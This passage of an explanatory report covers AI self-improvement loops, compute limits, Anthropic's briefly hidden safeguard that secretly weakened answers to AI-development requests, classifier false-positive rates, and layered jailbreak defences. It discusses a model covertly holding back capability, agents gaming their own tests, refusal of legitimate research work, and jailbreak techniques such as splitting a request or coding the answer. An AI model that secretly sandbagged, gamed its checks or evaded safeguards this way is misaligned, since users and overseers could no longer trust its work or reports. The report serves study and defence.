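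With the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used, progress would be almost 16,000 times slower. So a high λ makes the loop more explosive at a lab, but also puts anyone with less compute further behind.

This comparison is with a lab that has also automated its research. The small operator would still have plenty of researchers, but very little compute for their experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about half a million on a task that would take a person a working day. If future models matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A thousandth of that is still 2,000 to 200,000 researchers, while frontier companies employ only thousands of people to do this work.

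### Can better ideas replace experiments?

The simple equation leaves out the compute that experiments need. The main dispute about self-improvement is whether more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found in 2024 that returns to research might be high enough for a software explosion, though the evidence was mixed. Epoch AI later argued that compute would probably stop such an explosion early. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a new training method works, and experiments take compute. AI researchers could plan their experiments better and waste less compute, but after that they could only test more ideas by getting more chips. They would also need more experiments per discovery as good ideas became rarer.

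Economists can estimate this using data from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, reconstructs one such calculation and then criticises it. Epoch AI had pointed to a study of how easily American manufacturers can replace machinery with labour. If AI research worked the same way, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about six times faster on today's chips. Other estimates from the wider economy imply that the maximum speed-up is between 2 and about 100 times.

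Ho and Whitfill showed that a milder assumption is enough to make the loop fade. Suppose there is no hard limit, but compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending. Extra labour is then only a third as effective, so every estimate of *r* falls by two-thirds. Their central estimates drop from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6.

Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide. The studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to machinery changes by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. If that guess is right, better researchers alone could produce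 the whole speed-up that the manufacturing figure allows.

Davidson also argues that researchers can run more experiments on the same number of chips as algorithms improve. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many tests of a model at a given level of capability. They also don't need every approach to work. If large experiments become the obstacle, they can turn to small ones, better scaffolds or better training data.

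Sceptics answer that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest models. More efficient algorithms also make frontier models stronger, so a lab can run no more of these experiments than before. Davidson's best reply is that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress did not slow down. But total compute was also growing rapidly then, so we can't infer from this what would happen if it stopped growing.

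Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so they could check how strongly the companies shifted towards it. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour can readily replace compute and near 0 if adding more of one is useless without more of the other.

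The study produced two estimates from the same 27 data points. Counting raw compute gave 2.58, which favours Davidson. Counting near-frontier experiments instead gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the study's model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which favours the sceptics. The study also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, because it had a figure for only one company in one year. If that ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly.

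Another difficulty is that some ideas only help much in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains in those runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if most progress is like this, a lab that stopped adding compute would eventually stall however good its ideas were. They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers found ideas that suit large models because they were building large models. With fixed compute, they might have looked for different ones.

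Davidson put the chance of an extreme software explosion at 10% to 40% even with these bottlenecks. Such an explosion would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Whether this could happen at a leading lab is still disputed. Someone with a thousandth of the compute is in a worse position whichever side is right, because they cannot run near-frontier experiments and can only hope that what works on small models also works on large ones.

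### What small loops have achieved

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published an experiment called autoresearch. An agent edited the code for training a small language model, trained the model briefly and kept each change that improved it. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%, or about a sixth of a doubling in efficiency. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried the method overnight on a model trained on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

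Karpathy's training program was only 630 lines, and a frontier lab's is far bigger. He called scaling up the method "just engineering", but gains can shrink in a larger system. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, made one component of Gemini's training 23% faster but cut total training time by only 1%. Autoresearch was also not recursive, because the agent improved a different, much weaker model and was no better at research afterwards.

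The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) comes closer to a real loop. A coding agent rewrites its own scaffold, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps a growing archive of versions to build on. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent that fixes the bugs also writes the next version, so better coding should lead to better rewrites. The full system beat a variant in which the agent doing the rewriting never changed, which suggests that some of the improvement fed back into the rewriting.

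The company Weco AI tested this more directly in July 2026 with a system called AIDE², summarised in Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). An inner agent works on machine-learning problems while an outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, keeping a new version only if it beats the previous best. Over eight days and 100 attempts, the outer agent rejected about 90% of the changes and found seven successively better versions. The best ones outperformed an agent that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand for two years, including on tests not used during the search. Every version had the same budget, so the gains did not come from a larger budget.

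Weco then put one of the improved agents in charge of the outer loop. If self-improvement were compounding, this agent should have been better at finding improvements than the one it replaced. It levelled off after about 20 steps instead of 40, but its final results were not significantly better. Nested loops produce noisy measurements, so this doesn't rule out a modest effect. Reaching the same point in half the steps would also matter in the feedback equation, which depends on speed. But Weco itself said that the current system was nowhere near an intelligence explosion. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a 2026 survey, goes further, noting that even if agents do become better improvers for a few generations, they may not keep accelerating.

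Such loops level off partly because they need a fixed test to tell better versions from worse ones. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. Researchers there are working on a way past this limit. Letting the agent write its own test is risky because it could raise its scores by making the test easier.

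### Gains in scaffolds and gains in weights

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine both improved a scaffold without changing the underlying model, while Autoresearch improved the procedure for training a model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes models that improve their internal abilities from agents that adapt through tools, memory and feedback. The distinction matters because the two kinds of gain have very different costs and limits.

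Scaffold improvements are cheap and quick. Schmid's blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of compute improving the scaffold around Kimi K3, a Chinese model. With the new scaffold, the model solved 79 of the 89 tasks on a test of command-line work, up from 69. The new scaffold handled retries better and detected when the model was repeating itself without making progress. A user can start using such a change as soon as it passes its tests, so each round of improvement takes minutes or hours.

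But a scaffold mostly helps a model use the abilities it already has. It can make the model check its work or try again, and can break a hard problem into steps, but the model still has to be able to do each step. If a model fails half the time because of poor organisation, perfect organisation can at most double its success rate. Scaffold improvements are therefore more likely to produce a short burst of progress than a long run of doublings.

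Changing the weights can add abilities the model did not have and leaves much more room for improvement, but it takes far more compute, and large training runs take months. Retraining an existing model lies in between.

### What a jailbreak and modest compute could achieve

A jailbroken model gives its user research labour that runs on someone else's chips, which the simple calculation leaves out. Chan and colleagues estimate that a day of expert research would take about half a million tokens, which would cost $10 at an illustrative price of $20 per million. Real agents would cost more because they reread their notes at every step, but they would still be cheap compared with hiring people.

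The user's work doesn't improve the hosted model that does the research, which stays the same until its developer releases a better one. *R* in the equation is therefore fixed, and with fixed effort progress always fades. The loop closes only when the user's own model becomes good enough at research to replace the hosted one, and by then the user has nearly caught up with the frontier. The user also depends on the jailbreak continuing to work.

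The need to run experiments is the other limit. If the manufacturing figures apply here, extra labour can speed up research at most six times when the number of chips is fixed. Someone with a thousandth of a lab's compute could then reach only about 0.6% of the lab's present pace, however many AI researchers they used. If the limit is 32 times, near the bottom of the range that Davidson finds likely, they could reach about 3%. If there is no limit and labour and compute matter equally, they could match the lab's pace, but only with about 1,000 times as much research labour as the lab uses.

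Meanwhile, effective compute at the frontier doubles about every 3.7 months, according to *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026), which combines a seven-month doubling time for compute with an eight-month doubling time for algorithms. Someone whose hardware stays the same gains only from better algorithms. Even if they learned every new algorithm as soon as a lab discovered it, their effective compute would double only every eight months, less than half as often.

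A person with a jailbroken model and a few rented chips could build a much better scaffold fairly quickly. They could also retrain an open-weight model to do a particular kind of work well, especially coding or other work a program can grade, and leave out the refusals. The result could be stronger than any unrestricted model they could otherwise have used, and that may be enough to do harm. On the current evidence, they could not pretrain a general model that rivals the best ones or keep an accelerating loop going.

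These limits depend on the person having little compute. A rival company with a tenth of a leading lab's compute would be only 10 times slower if λ is 1, and about three times slower if λ is 0.5. It could also run experiments large enough to show what works near the frontier. An accidental loop inside a leading lab would not face these limits, since the lab already has the compute and can immediately use the improved model to work on its successor.

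## Deciding which AI-development requests to refuse

A developer worried about the deliberate pathway can try to stop its model from helping people build AI, but it then has to decide which requests to refuse. This is harder than it is for weapons, because a great many people ask for help with training code and nearly all of them are doing ordinary work. By contrast, very few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily, and the answer is dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

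Suppose someone asks an AI model to fix a program that trains a language model across several chips. A student might be running it on eight rented chips for a course. A safety researcher might be training a small model on filtered data to see whether the filtering makes it more honest. A rival company might be about to run it on 50,000 chips. All of them could paste in the same file and error message. They differ in how much compute they have, what they want the trained model for and how carefully they will handle it, and none of that is in the code.

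The harm is also less direct. Better training code helps someone finish their next model a little sooner, and whether that is bad depends on the model and who controls it. When Anthropic restricted this kind of help in June 2026, it said it was still uncertain how severe the risk was. Building AI is also legal, and it is how the company that refuses these requests makes its money.

### The Fable 5 safeguard and its reversal

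Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post described classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and Anthropic would tell the user. A fourth safeguard appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. It covered "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model), and Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many chips, and AI chip design.

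*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, reproduces the original paragraph. According to that paragraph, Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic could rewrite the prompt before the model read it, use a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

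Anthropic gave two reasons. First, it did not want to speed up other developers whose systems might be as risky as its own but have weaker safeguards. Second, its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. Such a ban only restrains people who intend to obey it, and Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms."

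The backlash began within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, calling the hidden limit "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own project to build an AI scientist, objected that it would hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. OpenAI's Boaz Barak also criticized it.

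Anthropic gave in late the following evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and programmers using Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, its interface for software, would get a refusal with a reason. On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the system card to match.

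Anthropic's reversal changed how the safeguard worked but did not remove it. The company told Fortune (2026) that it would continue to downgrade some requests, partly because of the ban on building competitors. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison welcomed the new openness but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### The limit in later models

Anthropic has kept the limit, which its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The summary of its September system card for Fable 5.1 and the opening of *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) both mention safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI development. The limit covers "a narrow set" of tasks, and the examples now include writing kernels for certain non-standard chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic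 operation, such as multiplying matrices, efficiently on a particular chip.

Anthropic has also extended the limit to a cheaper model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers, while Opus 5 has none for AI development.

| Model | What happens to a flagged AI-development request |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, at launch | Fable answers, with hidden weakening |
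| Fable 5, after the reversal | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, under the current rules | Visible fallback to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Visible fallback to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | No classifier for these requests |

This describes Anthropic's apps. On the API, a flagged request simply fails unless the programmer has set up a fallback.

Anthropic's examples nearly all involve work for organisations with a lot of chips. They leave out retraining open-weight models and writing scaffolds, which are the realistic options for someone with a few rented chips. The limit is therefore aimed at well-funded rivals and probably does little to stop an individual from building a moderately stronger model that doesn't refuse requests.

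### Refusing, falling back or weakening the answer

A refusal is the simplest response to a forbidden request, but it gives nothing to either a real violator or someone the classifier has flagged by mistake. A fallback gives both of them a competent answer, which is easier on the person flagged by mistake but is a drawback when the user is a real violator.

Sending a request to a fallback model withholds only the difference in capability between the two models. On Anthropic's test of speeding up the training of a small language model, Opus 4.8's average speedup was nearly half that of Fable 5's underlying model and still far above the human benchmark. One task can't represent all of AI research, but the result suggests that a rival sent to Opus 4.8 still had a very useful assistant.

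The fallback model also improves over time. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 for these requests, and it says Opus 5 is stronger "across the board". If the fallback always stays one or two models behind, a rival still receives each improvement, but later. That may be enough if the aim is to delay the spread of the newest abilities, but it wouldn't be if Opus 5's help were dangerous in itself.

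Anthropic is stricter when even a weaker answer would give away what it wants to protect. If someone tries to make a Fable model reveal its internal reasoning, which a competitor could use as training data, Anthropic blocks the request and does not offer another model.

Weakening an answer differs from refusing because the user may act on the weakened answer. Someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but someone who gets poor training code may run it for a week on expensive hardware before finding that something is wrong. This makes weakening more effective against a developer's rival, but a student or safety researcher whom the classifier had flagged by mistake would lose the same week. Anthropic had said that Fable 5 would still respond helpfully and never said that it would insert errors, but users could not check how much their answers had been weakened.

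### Telling the user

The best argument for hiding a safeguard is that telling people when it triggers helps them get around it. Someone who wants to fool a classifier can send thousands of slightly different prompts and build on the ones that get through. This is easy when every failure comes with a message, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that it is much harder when the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer.

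Hiding the safeguard could also let the developer make it narrower. If attackers can find its exact boundary, the developer needs a safety margin, which catches more harmless requests. When Anthropic made the Fable 5 safeguard visible, its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

It is less clear that hiding would have worked against the people Anthropic was most worried about. A commenter on the essay argued that a serious adversary would spend a few hours studying the weak answers, learn to recognise them and treat them as refusals. Another commenter doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's best work may not know what is missing. The second commenter has a point, but a rival could give the same task to Opus 4.8 and get suspicious if the newer model did no better.

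The essay also asks why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards if hiding works so well. For example, a model could pretend to search a company's software for weaknesses and report finding none. There may be a good answer, but hiding was an odd choice for the one category where Anthropic both was unsure how serious the danger was and had an obvious commercial interest.

The drawbacks of hiding a safeguard are easier to see. Users can't report a mistake if they don't know a classifier has flagged them, and user complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more accurate. A company could also apply a hidden safeguard to more requests over time, and outsiders would notice only that the model seemed worse. Some critics worried that academics could no longer test Fable 5 fairly, because they wouldn't know whether they were testing the full model or a weakened version.

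The safeguard is a particular problem for AI safety research, because much of that research involves training models. Suppose a researcher uses Fable 5 to write code for a new method of making models more honest, and the method doesn't work. The researcher cannot tell whether the idea was bad or Fable 5 wrote worse code than it could have. According to the essay, almost none of the many friends in safety research its author had spoken to could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, and they were very reluctant to use the model at all. The safeguard was supposed to affect 0.03% of traffic, but it discouraged a much larger group of people whose requests might never have been flagged.

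In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert objected that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned AI". The essay compares the company's proposal for its model to a long-standing fear among safety researchers, that an AI will appear to help while secretly holding back. Anthropic's system card discusses the risk that a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers. A hidden safeguard would have made such sabotage harder to notice, because customers would have had an innocent explanation for strangely poor work.

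Calling the policy "secret sabotage" was a little unfair, since Anthropic had disclosed it, however obscurely. But knowing that the policy exists doesn't help a user work out why a particular answer is bad. A notice does make a classifier easier to attack, but the developer can respond by testing and strengthening it. Anthropic was right to change course, because lost trust and unreliable research results are harder to repair.

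### How often a flag is right

When the requests a classifier looks for are rare, most of the requests it flags can be false positives, even if it is accurate. Suppose that 0.01% of requests are for frontier AI development, and that the classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are for frontier AI development, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags about 500 of the other 999,900, so only about one in six of its roughly 599 flags is correct.

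Catching the last real request would barely change this. The false positives make the difference:

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Wrong flags per million requests | Share of all flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 500 | 17% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% |

The result also depends on how rare frontier-development requests are. If they made up only 0.001% of all requests, about one in fifty flags from the classifier in the first row would be correct.

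These numbers are invented, but they help interpret the real ones. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, lists AI development among the categories with "low volumes of false positives". In the example, 500 wrong flags in a million requests is a low volume, yet they make up five out of six flags. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic has the same limitation, because it doesn't separate the rivals from everyone else.

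Small rates also add up for people who use agents. An agent that sends 2,000 harmless requests in a day would get one wrong flag on average and have about a 63% chance of at least one. After a flag, a conversation in Anthropic's apps stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. On the API, later requests in a conversation that has fallen back can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour.

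Users can trigger a flag without typing anything suspicious, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A safety researcher who asks an innocent question about a folder of training code is therefore more likely to be flagged than someone who asks the same question with no files attached. One early user of Fable 5 reported being downgraded to Opus 4.8 after asking the model to fix doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The biology classifier was even more sensitive at first. Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI triggered it by asking "What is protein?", though the same question worked normally within days.

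Whether one correct flag in six is good enough depends on what happens to flagged users. If the five wrongly flagged users see a notice and get a slightly weaker answer, most of them lose very little. The same classifier would be a poor basis for banning accounts, and a worse one for secretly giving people bad code.

Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks in this category, even though the user gets no output, to discourage people from testing the classifiers on a large scale. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a 2,000-token prompt costs 1.6 cents, so 10,000 attempts would cost $160. That is unlikely to deter a company that trains frontier models, and researchers whose harmless requests are blocked pay too.

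### Judging the topic or the customer

The calculation above treats every request separately, but a rival's requests would come in large numbers from a few accounts. Suppose two customers each send 2,000 requests a month. One is an ordinary programmer, who gets one wrong flag. The other is an AI company, and 10% of its requests are for frontier development, so it gets about 198 correct flags and one wrong one. The flag counts would be enough to tell the two apart without anyone reading the requests.

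The difficult case is a university group that trains small models from scratch. Its code may constantly look like frontier development, so it could trigger as many flags as the company. To treat the two differently, Anthropic would have to know who they are and how much compute they have.

Anthropic already lets cybersecurity professionals and life-science organisations apply for fewer restrictions through its verification programmes, and it has said it wants to give biologists trusted access to its models' strongest abilities in their field. Its help pages list no such programme for AI research. A safety researcher whose requests keep getting flagged can edit them, use a weaker model or send feedback. Anthropic says it is considering "account trust signals" as it refines the safeguards on its Opus models, but it does not explain what those signals are.

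Judging requests only by topic has some advantages. The same rule applies to everyone, including a rival that buys access through another company, and nobody has to prove who they are. AI researchers everywhere use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so it is hard to tell which accounts belong to competitors.

The terms of service don't draw a better line. The consumer version bans using Claude for competing products, including any use "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, that ban could cover the student with eight chips. The classifiers are supposed to enforce this contract, but they cover much less than it prohibits.

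A verification programme for AI research would address the strongest practical complaint, that the limit gets in the way of safety work. But it would put Anthropic in an awkward position, because the company would be deciding which of its competitors and critics could use its best product. It has little to gain by turning away a cancer laboratory. An outside body could vet the AI research applicants instead, and Anthropic could keep the right to monitor how they used the model.

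### What other developers' rules cover

The thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set for AI research do not tell a model which users it should turn away.

Published rules for model behaviour give little guidance on these requests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ruled out help with weapons of mass destruction. They also barred models from pursuing aims of their own, such as collecting compute, but had no rule against helping a user build AI. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a short list of things the model must never do, and helping people develop AI isn't on it. The limit on Fable models comes from separate classifiers. If a request gets past those, the model has no specific rule requiring it to decline.

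Lee judged in June that Fable 5's filters as a whole were almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's. A customer who can't get this kind of help from Anthropic may therefore be able to get it from a competitor, which limits how much any single company can achieve by refusing.

### Who the limit should bind

Jeremy Howard, of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was restricting the wrong people. In a thread reproduced by Willison (2026), he proposed that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could still use it for that purpose. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that power would not concentrate in one company. Howard does not want to slow AI down himself, but he argued that a company that does should restrict its own use first.

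The proposal would not stop the frontier from advancing. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some measure and the runner-up scores 90. The leader stops, and the runner-up uses the leader's model to build one that scores 105. The former leader can then use that model to reach 110. Progress might be slower than it is today, since the leader always has to wait. More companies would also end up close to the frontier, including some of the careless ones that Anthropic is worried about.

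Howard still has a point about a weakness in Anthropic's case. The company said it was concerned about the overall pace of AI development, but it contributes a good deal to that pace. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In a video for investors that month, co-founder Tom Brown described how Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. Moving to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. Claude wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels, and kernel work for certain non-standard chips is among the tasks Anthropic now withholds from customers. Brown also presented Anthropic's discoveries of ways to save compute as a competitive advantage, and expected Claude to eventually make them by itself.

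The best defence of this arrangement is that some developers are more careful than others. If Anthropic takes more precautions than its rivals, it may be safer for Anthropic to move quickly than for every developer to do so. A comfortable lead could also let it slow down later. But outsiders would have to take the company's word that it is more careful, and the hidden safeguard made that harder. Ball wrote that the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs." He had worked on AI policy in government, so his reaction suggests that the episode could also damage policymakers' view of safety measures in general.

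Some details look more like commercial protection than safety. Anthropic's guide for programmers describes the forbidden requests as ones that could help develop "competing AI models", and the same classifier applies to a rival with excellent safeguards and a reckless one. But a company that cared only about competition would probably have restricted Opus 5 as well, and it might also have restricted scaffolds and the retraining of open-weight models. Anthropic probably has both motives. The safety argument may still be right, but the commercial motive is a good reason to want someone outside Anthropic to check it.

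The limit also slows the strongest rivals less than the weaker ones. OpenAI has its own powerful models, and a chart reproduced by Willison shows its median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August. The developers who depend on access to Fable are mostly smaller companies, universities and makers of open models. If Anthropic advances at twice its old pace and an outsider at the old pace, the gap between them grows each year by a year's progress at the old pace. If the fallback model lets the outsider work at one and a half times the old pace, the gap grows half as fast.

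The reversal did not settle this part of Lambert's complaint. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was within its rights, and he had asked why it didn't use an ordinary visible classifier for AI research. But he builds models for a living, and the best one available is still restricted for some of that work. He concluded that people need open models they can change and control themselves. Such models would spread power more widely, but careless developers could also use them to get the help that Anthropic is trying to withhold, since nobody can impose a classifier on a model that runs on someone else's computer.

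A rule that bound the leading companies as well as their customers would answer Howard's objection better than a promise from any one company. It would need an inspector who could see how each company uses its own models. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic provided only some of this oversight.

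## Building and testing safeguards against jailbreaks

A limit on AI-development help is only useful if people can't easily get around it. No single safeguard is reliable enough, so Anthropic combines several. It trains the model to refuse, monitors the model's internal activity, runs classifiers on the conversation, and deliberately blocks some borderline requests. It also looks for suspicious patterns across requests, invites outsiders to attack the safeguards, and fixes the weaknesses they find. Anthropic designed and tested most of these measures to prevent help with weapons and cyberattacks, and some of them work less well for AI development.

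### Refusal training

Refusal training works well against people who openly ask for something harmful. When Anthropic sent Fable 5 single harmful requests in seven languages, about 97% of its answers did not help with the harm. The model refused only 0.01% of requests that were sensitive but acceptable. In another test, a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, and the underlying model refused the later parts because of what the earlier ones already added up to.

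In September, Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes gave in after first refusing. It was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to play an extremist when the user described the request as an academic or historical exercise.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that training could ever fix this completely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

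P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

The weight α is the share of the badly behaved component before anyone has typed a prompt, and training makes it smaller. But a prompt changes the weights. Each sentence that is more typical of the badly behaved component shifts the mixture towards it, much as each piece of evidence shifts a detective's suspicion towards one suspect. The number β measures how far a typical sentence of this kind shifts it. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad component, within a margin ε, and that its length in sentences is:

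(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making a behaviour much rarer barely lengthens the prompt needed to bring it out. Experiments on Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With ε at 0.1, those values give a prompt of about one to seven sentences. Training that made the behaviour a million times rarer would add at most three more. Wolf and colleagues also conjectured, based on some evidence, that refusal training makes bad behaviour rarer but increases β, which would make the behaviour easier to bring out.

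The proof assumes that the bad behaviour has some probability to begin with, so the result doesn't apply to anything that training has removed entirely. It also assumes that the two components remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets, that the weights stay fixed, and that the developer accepts a long enough prompt. The experiments used separately trained models as stand-ins for the two components and tested traits such as agreeableness, not skilled technical work. The theorem covers only the model itself, which is a good reason to have a separate classifier that ends the conversation, since the classifier is not part of the mixture.

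Refusal training matters even less for AI development, because Claude has no specific rule against helping with it. Safeguards in this area therefore depend almost entirely on the classifiers.

### Classifiers and probes

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a "constitution", in this case a written description of what to block and what to allow. The company can cover a new subject by changing the description and generating new examples.

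*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. The paper's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

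This took more computation, so they added a *probe*. As a model processes text, it produces a long list of internal numbers for each word or word fragment. A probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. It averages the score over neighbouring words so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The model already calculates the internal numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, it needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, compared with eight billion for a small separate model.

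In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The system then uses both scores to decide whether to block the exchange. Combining them works better than using either alone because probes and classifiers tend to make different mistakes. Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the same two-stage design.

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to find jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

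| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost compared with the first system | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

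The last system had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, and nobody found a universal one in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. But that rate is based on one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to establish how much safer the system is. At the first system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The fall in cost is much better established, and it also matters for safety because it lets a developer afford to check all its traffic.

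The paper emphasises that refusals fell from 0.38% of real traffic under the original 2025 system to 0.05% under the new design. Most of that improvement came before the new design, since Anthropic's more recent version of the old system refused only 0.073%.

Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but according to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bug bounty may therefore turn up no universal jailbreak only because the best attackers did not take part.

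Many jailbreaks make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This is a bigger drawback for someone building AI than for someone who wants a forbidden fact. Flagged AI-development requests go to Opus 5 anyway, so a jailbreak doesn't help if it makes Fable worse than Opus 5. But the loss varied a lot between the two jailbreaks, and a better one might reduce capability very little.

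### Blocking borderline requests and monitoring accounts

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer sets the score at which the system blocks the exchange. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless to create a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak that slightly lowers the score may unlock only something harmless, such as help finding a simple bug, while dangerous requests stay blocked. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

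A margin is harder to justify for AI development because the requests just outside the forbidden area are ordinary machine-learning work. It also does little against a jailbreak that disguises what a request is about, because the disguise can move the request's score from one end of the scale to the other.

All of these layers check one conversation at a time. To find attacks spread over many conversations, a company has to keep records and compare them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. One of the reasons it gave was to catch attacks spread across many requests. It deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. If someone spent eleven weeks building a model, Anthropic would therefore have no record of most of the work by the end, unless it kept a separate count of flags for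 longer.

### Testing Fable 5

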